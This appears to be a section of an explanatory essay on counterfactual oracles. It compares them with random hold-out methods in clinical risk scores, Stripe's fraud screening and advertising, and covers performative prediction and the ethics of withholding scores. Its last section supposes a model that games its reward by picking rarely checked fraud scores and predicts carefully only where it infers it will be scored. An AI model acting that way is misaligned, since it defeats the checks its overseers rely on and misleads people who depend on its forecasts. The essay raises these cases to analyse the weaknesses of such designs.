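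Asking about events whose outcomes are still undecided removes most of these leaks, but training must again wait for the answers. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains only on questions that resolve after the model has made its forecast, and its computer-generated questions resolve within three to seven days. Han and colleagues store each forecast, add the reward when the outcome is known and then update the model. Eight days of this training, with 500 questions a day, generally improved the forecasts of three small models. The paper lists longer delays as an unsolved limitation.

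#### The missing coin flip

Han, Turtel and their colleagues describe training that doesn't use random erasure. Because the events are in the past, the label is independent of the answer without it. But the training lacks the guarantee that random selection would provide, since questions from a prediction market are not a random sample of the questions users will ask.

*FutureWorld* would need few changes to become a counterfactual oracle, because it already stores forecasts until their outcomes arrive. Its operators would have to publish most of the forecasts and train only on a random share that they keep hidden, so they would lose most of the labels. If they hid 1% of the forecasts (p = 1%) and a third of the results still didn't arrive on time, 500 questions a day would yield about three labels instead of more than 300.

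## Random held-out cases in medicine, fraud screening and advertising

Hospitals, payment companies and advertising platforms use models whose predictions change the outcomes, and they have to retrain those models on the results. By contrast, a language model's forecast usually doesn't affect how a prediction market question resolves. If training a counterfactual oracle is as ordinary as Dai argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, people in medicine, fraud screening and advertising should have come up with random held-out cases without having heard of oracles, and some have. The payment company Stripe uses them, following earlier work on advertising, and statisticians have proposed them for medicine.

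### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (2020) extended supervised learning to cases where the choice of model changes the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a repeating cycle in which developers optimise a model and using it shifts the data. The shift does not always confirm the prediction. In an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), a forecast about the spread of a disease prompts drastic public health measures, which make the forecast look wrong.

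As before, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for a case and F for its outcome. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes when people use the model. The model's average loss ℓ on the data that it produces is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = 𝔼[ℓ(θ; x, F)], with x and F drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

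In the company example, the self-confirming forecast of 67% is stable. The optimal forecast is 100%, but it isn't stable because retraining would lower it to 95%. A stable forecast can also be poor. The 67% forecast has an average penalty of 0.22, close to the worst possible value of 0.25, which occurs at a forecast of 46%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable point end up at the model with the highest performative risk.

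According to the survey, the field aims to find models that work well on the data they themselves produce. A counterfactual oracle's forecast of 10% is neither stable nor optimal in this sense, because it describes a world where nobody reads the forecast. Medical statisticians also want this kind of prediction.

### Risk scores and their successors

A clinical risk score estimates a patient's chance of an illness or complication. QRISK3, for example, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and a high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins. If the statins work, fewer patients with high scores fall ill. A new score trained on their records will then underestimate the risk for similar patients.

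In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) compare this to flu vaccination. A high risk of flu motivates people to get vaccinated. The risk then looks low, and someone who considers only the new figures might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

They also work out what happens if a hospital keeps replacing its score in this way. Let h(r) be a patient's risk after doctors have acted on a score of r. With perfect training, the next score is h(r), then h(h(r)), and so on. Since a higher score leads to more treatment, h slopes downwards, and exactly one score equals the risk that results when doctors act on it. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores generally never reach it and end up alternating between two values.

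Suppose a patient's risk under usual care is 50%, and for each percentage point in the score, doctors add enough treatment to lower the risk by 0.8 points. The first score is 50%, and treatment lowers the risk to 10%. The second score is therefore 10%, so doctors add little treatment and the risk rises to 42%. Later scores swing less and settle at about 28%. If the treatment added for each point lowered the risk by a full point, the scores would alternate between 50% and 0% forever.

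Even the stable score of 28% is bad for this patient. Doctors respond to it with only 56% as much treatment as they gave after the first score, so the risk stays at 28% when they could have lowered it to 10%. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, make the same point with similar numbers.

Liley and colleagues suggested holding out some patients in each period. Nobody calculates a score for them, and their doctors treat them as they normally would. The next score is trained only on these patients' records, so it estimates the risk under usual care, which is the medical equivalent of the outcome when nobody reads the oracle's prediction. Usual care includes any treatment the doctors choose, so this is not the risk without treatment.

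Two easier sources of data don't work as well as randomly held-out cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using patients who had a score but received no treatment. Doctors had reasons not to treat these patients, often a low score, so the patients don't represent everyone else. The other option is to record each treatment and subtract its effect, but medical records seldom show how much a score influenced a doctor's decision.

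### How many patients to hold out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size of the held-out group by minimising the total cost

k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was trained on n held-out patients. This is the same trade-off as in the formula for the best scoring probability, and when the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best n again grows as the square root of N.

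Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin reduces the risk to about 63% of its untreated level but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest risk. Of the 400,000 women over five years, the best number to hold out was 10,271, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, with weaker assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gave 13,313. The expected numbers of cases were almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. They recommend a group that is too large rather than too small, because harm can rise much faster when the group is too small.

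The paper gives two estimates of the rate of pre-eclampsia when doctors have no score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Under these estimates, holding out 10,271 women would cause roughly 17 to 32 additional cases over five years, while using the score for everyone else would prevent several hundred or more. The figures are rough, partly because the original ASPRE data were not available, so the team used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves.

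They also prove a general result under simplifying assumptions, including that the true risk keeps drifting. If an old score is kept, or retrained on treated patients, the loss relative to a perfect score grows at least in proportion to the population, N. With a hold-out group and suitably frequent updates, the loss can grow as N to the power of 2/3, so a population eight times as large would have four times the loss instead of eight. This loss excludes cases of illness that even a perfect score could not prevent.

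Doctors can weaken the method by learning from the score. After years of seeing ASPRE results, a doctor may guess a held-out patient's score and treat her accordingly, much as investors may still react to last week's forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this a minor problem if the habit lasts, since it then becomes part of usual care. Otherwise, they suggest assigning separate doctors to held-out patients. In some settings, hospitals could also give held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion and not tell doctors which patients received it.

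### The objection to withholding scores

A patient without a score may miss a treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes a conflict between the individual patient and the population. A doctor has a duty to consider an accurate score if one is available, but if every doctor does so, the next score will be less accurate and all later patients will be worse off.

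They compare three ways to choose the held-out patients.

- **Simple random sampling** gives the most representative data, but takes place without the patients' consent.
- **Random selection of whole hospitals or areas** gives everyone in the same place the same standard of care. It makes care depend on where people live, and the chosen places may be unrepresentative.
- **Volunteers** respect patients' choices best, but people who volunteer differ from those who don't, so the new score may be less accurate for groups that rarely take part.

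In the UK, developers don't always need consent to train a score on health records, and doctors don't need it to use one. Chislett and colleagues think that deliberately withholding a score may still require consent, because withholding it serves other people's interests. They add that if going without a score could cause serious harm, a hold-out group may be unjustifiable even if everyone in it volunteered.

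Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a hold-out group confines the harm to a few people, whereas every alternative makes the scores worse for everyone. By the estimates above, a held-out woman's chance of pre-eclampsia would rise by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Many people would accept an increase of that size for a mild illness, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention tooth decay as an easier case. They concede that if even one missing score is unacceptable, hospitals must accept less accurate scores. This limits random selection, because better statistics cannot make a patient willing to go without a score. Chislett and colleagues noted in 2024 that hold-out groups were not yet standard practice.

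### Accurate scores that harm patients

Medical predictions can also confirm themselves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold, they stop receiving ECMO and more of them may die. Doctors would then not find out if better machines had since made ECMO worthwhile for these patients.

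van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that ordinary accuracy checks can miss such harm. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from exactly the patients it helped.

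A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. AUC, a standard measure, is the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. The AUC was 0.65 when everyone received radiotherapy, and it rises to 0.75 under the new policy because the two groups' survival rates are further apart. The hospital could see this as success, although one in five patients with fast-growing tumours now dies within six months because of the policy.

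A random hold-out group would reveal the harm. If doctors treated held-out patients as before, 40% of those with fast-growing tumours would survive, compared with 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours who weren't held out. But retraining the model on the held-out patients would not correct the policy. The new model would predict 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and 70% for slow-growing ones. Those predictions are accurate for usual care, but the hospital would again withhold radiotherapy from the wrong patients. People who act on a counterfactual oracle's forecast face the same limitation, because a correct forecast of what happens if nobody reads it doesn't show which response will help.

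A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then its use either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients for whom the change made no difference. A model can therefore become less accurate because it helped, for example when doctors treat patients with high scores and fewer of them fall ill.

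Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving some randomly chosen care-givers access to it and comparing outcomes. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't randomly withhold anything. Doctors treat patients whose score is above a threshold, and researchers compare those just above it with those just below it. The model and the threshold can change over time. In one simulation, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive clinic by 24.0 percentage points; the true figure was 24.7. However, it measures the effect only near the threshold, so it can't show what would have happened to patients with very high scores under usual care and doesn't replace the hold-out group as a source of training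 data.

### Releasing blocked payments

A payment company that blocks suspicious payments never learns whether they were fraudulent. In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how Stripe deals with this. Its model gives each payment a fraud risk score, and in his example the company blocks everything above 50. A year later, engineers train a new model in the same way and it performs much worse. The main cause is that the new data lacks most of the fraud the first model blocked, though fraudsters may also have adapted.

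The remedy is to let a random 5% of the would-be-blocked payments through and wait to see whether the cardholders dispute them. Manapat illustrates this with a million invented payments:

| Score | Payments | Outcome known | Known to be fraud | Estimated total fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 similar ones, so it gets a weight of 20 in training. Without the released payments, the fraud rate in the training data would be 1.1%, compared with a true rate of 9%. Adding the 5,000 released payments without weights would raise it only to 1.5%, but adding them with weights raises it to 9%. The company can also estimate that its model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Real fraud is much rarer, at about one in 1,000 payments according to Stripe's *How we built it*.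 At that rate, a million payments would contain about 1,000 frauds, and releasing 5% of the blocked ones would yield at most 50 confirmed cases.

Releasing a fraudulent payment costs money, so Manapat recommends varying the release rate with the score. The company can release many payments that score just above 50, which are the most informative because the model is least certain about them. It might release only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those that score 100. He compares this to having a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses, such as $10,000.

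The low rates make the performance estimates noisy in practice, as expected in theory for weighted estimates. A payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of being released gets a weight of 10,000 if it is released. Stripe tracked its model's performance over the previous 90 days, and the estimates jumped whenever a single payment with a very high weight entered or left that period. Manapat advised choosing the rates carefully and making sure there is enough data.

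Repeated attempts are another problem. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Manapat therefore advises releasing or blocking all the attempts in a session together, which resembles the rule against asking an oracle again after an erasure.

Labels arrive slowly here too. Cardholders may take up to two months to notice and dispute a payment, so the engineers in Manapat's example leave out the latest 60 days when they train and test a model. They don't have to hide the score from everyone, as an oracle's designers do, but they must make sure nobody acts on it before the cardholder decides whether to dispute the payment. If staff reviewed a released payment because of its high score and refunded it, the label would depend on the score again.

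### Randomised advertising

Manapat said that a paper from Microsoft and Facebook on advertising models inspired Stripe's method. An advertising platform predicts which ads people will click and shows those ads most prominently, but prominence itself attracts clicks. For example, two equally attractive ads, A and B, might each get clicks from 4% of visitors in the top position and 1% in the lower one. If the model happens to put A on top, A looks four times as popular in the data, so the model keeps it there.

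To correct this, the platform can choose the order by a coin flip on a small share of pages. With 1% of a million daily page views, each ad gets about 5,000 views in the top position. That is enough to estimate its click rate there to within about 0.3 percentage points, and the apparent difference between the ads disappears within a day. The platform also learns the label, whether the user clicked, within seconds or minutes. Chislett and colleagues note that withholding a prediction is easy to justify when it only concerns an ad click.

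Platforms can also randomise less visibly, by slightly varying a setting, such as the minimum score an ad needs to appear at the top, and recording the value used on each page. To estimate what would happen under a different typical value, they give more weight to pages whose value would then be more common. This works only for small changes, because the estimate for a large change would depend on a few pages with enormous weights.

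Advertisers react more slowly than visitors, and randomising pages can miss their reaction. Suppose a higher minimum price brings in 5% more revenue on a random 1% of pages. Advertisers hardly notice, because prices on the other 99% are unchanged. If the platform then raises the price everywhere, they may lower their bids and the gain may vanish. The experiment correctly measures the effect with unchanged bids, but the platform wants to know the effect after bids adjust. Pages are randomised separately but share the same advertisers, just as ten banks with separate oracles share the same investors. The platform could instead randomise by advertiser, or model how bids settle after a small change.

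### How closely the cases match

All three cases meet the first of Dai's four conditions, a supervised loss, so the last column of the table covers only the other three conditions.

| Case | What is withheld | From whom | Share | Wait for the label | Dai's other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-eclampsia score (proposed) | The risk score | Doctor and patient | About 2.6% of women | About six months | Label: independent unless doctors guess the score. Learning: every five years. Selection: random, shortly before each update |
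| Fraud screening at Stripe | The decision to block | The payment system | 5% of would-be-blocked payments in the basic example, or a rate that falls as the score rises | Up to about two months | Label: independent if nobody acts on the score. Learning: periodic. Selection: random, at rates that may depend on the score |
| Advertising | The model's choice of order | Visitors | 1% of pages in the example above | Seconds to minutes | Label: independent for a given page, but advertisers react over time. Learning: as often as the platform retrains. Selection: random |

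None of the three methods matches an oracle exactly. The medical one comes closest in what it predicts, since its score estimates what would happen without the score, but its learning is far from continuous. Stripe's method is in real use, but its random selection depends on the model's output. All three support Dai's view that random selection is ordinary statistics. Their users also run into the problems that theory predicts for an oracle, including lost benefits, noisy estimates and late labels.

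### If the model could reason about its scoring

The models in these fields turn measurements into a number or a ranking. A risk score, like the small network in the 26-company experiment, has no representation of the hold-out group or of the program that compares it with the outcome. The fact that risk scores work well is therefore weak evidence about how a system that could model its own scoring would behave, and some arrangements that are harmless for a risk score could fail with such a system.

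Stripe's release rates vary with the fraud score, which could reward a model for choosing scores that are rarely checked. Suppose a model is trained to maximize its reward. It receives 0 for each payment that stays blocked and a penalty for each released payment, equal to the squared distance between its forecast and the outcome. If engineers weight each released payment by 1 divided by its release probability, the probability cancels out on average, and the model gains nothing by choosing a rarely checked score. But engineers who want steadier estimates may cap the weights, say at 100. A fraud score of 100 with a release probability of one in 10,000 would then carry only a hundredth of its proper average penalty.

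For a payment with a 60% chance of fraud, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of certain fraud would have an expected penalty of 0.40 with full weights but only 0.004 with the cap. A reward-maximising model would therefore call doubtful payments certain fraud, and the company would block almost all of them without finding out that many were legitimate. A supervised learner doesn't follow this incentive, because its gradient ignores the effect of its score on the release probability. However, the cap would still make it learn too little from the payments with the largest weights.

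Holding out whole hospitals has a similar weakness. The hospital's name reveals whether anyone will read the score, so a model that receives the name could give careful predictions in held-out hospitals and different ones elsewhere. There is no reason to expect this of an ordinary risk score, and the designers of an oracle could remove the name from its input. But a capable system might still identify the hospital from its patients' records. Flipping a coin after each answer avoids this problem, because nothing in the input can reveal how the coin will land.

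Fraud screening involves people who reason about how the system treats them. A fraudster who keeps retrying a card exploits the release rule without knowing its details, so Stripe had to switch to randomising whole sessions. These attempts are evidence of how outsiders respond to random release, but the fraud model itself had no part in them.
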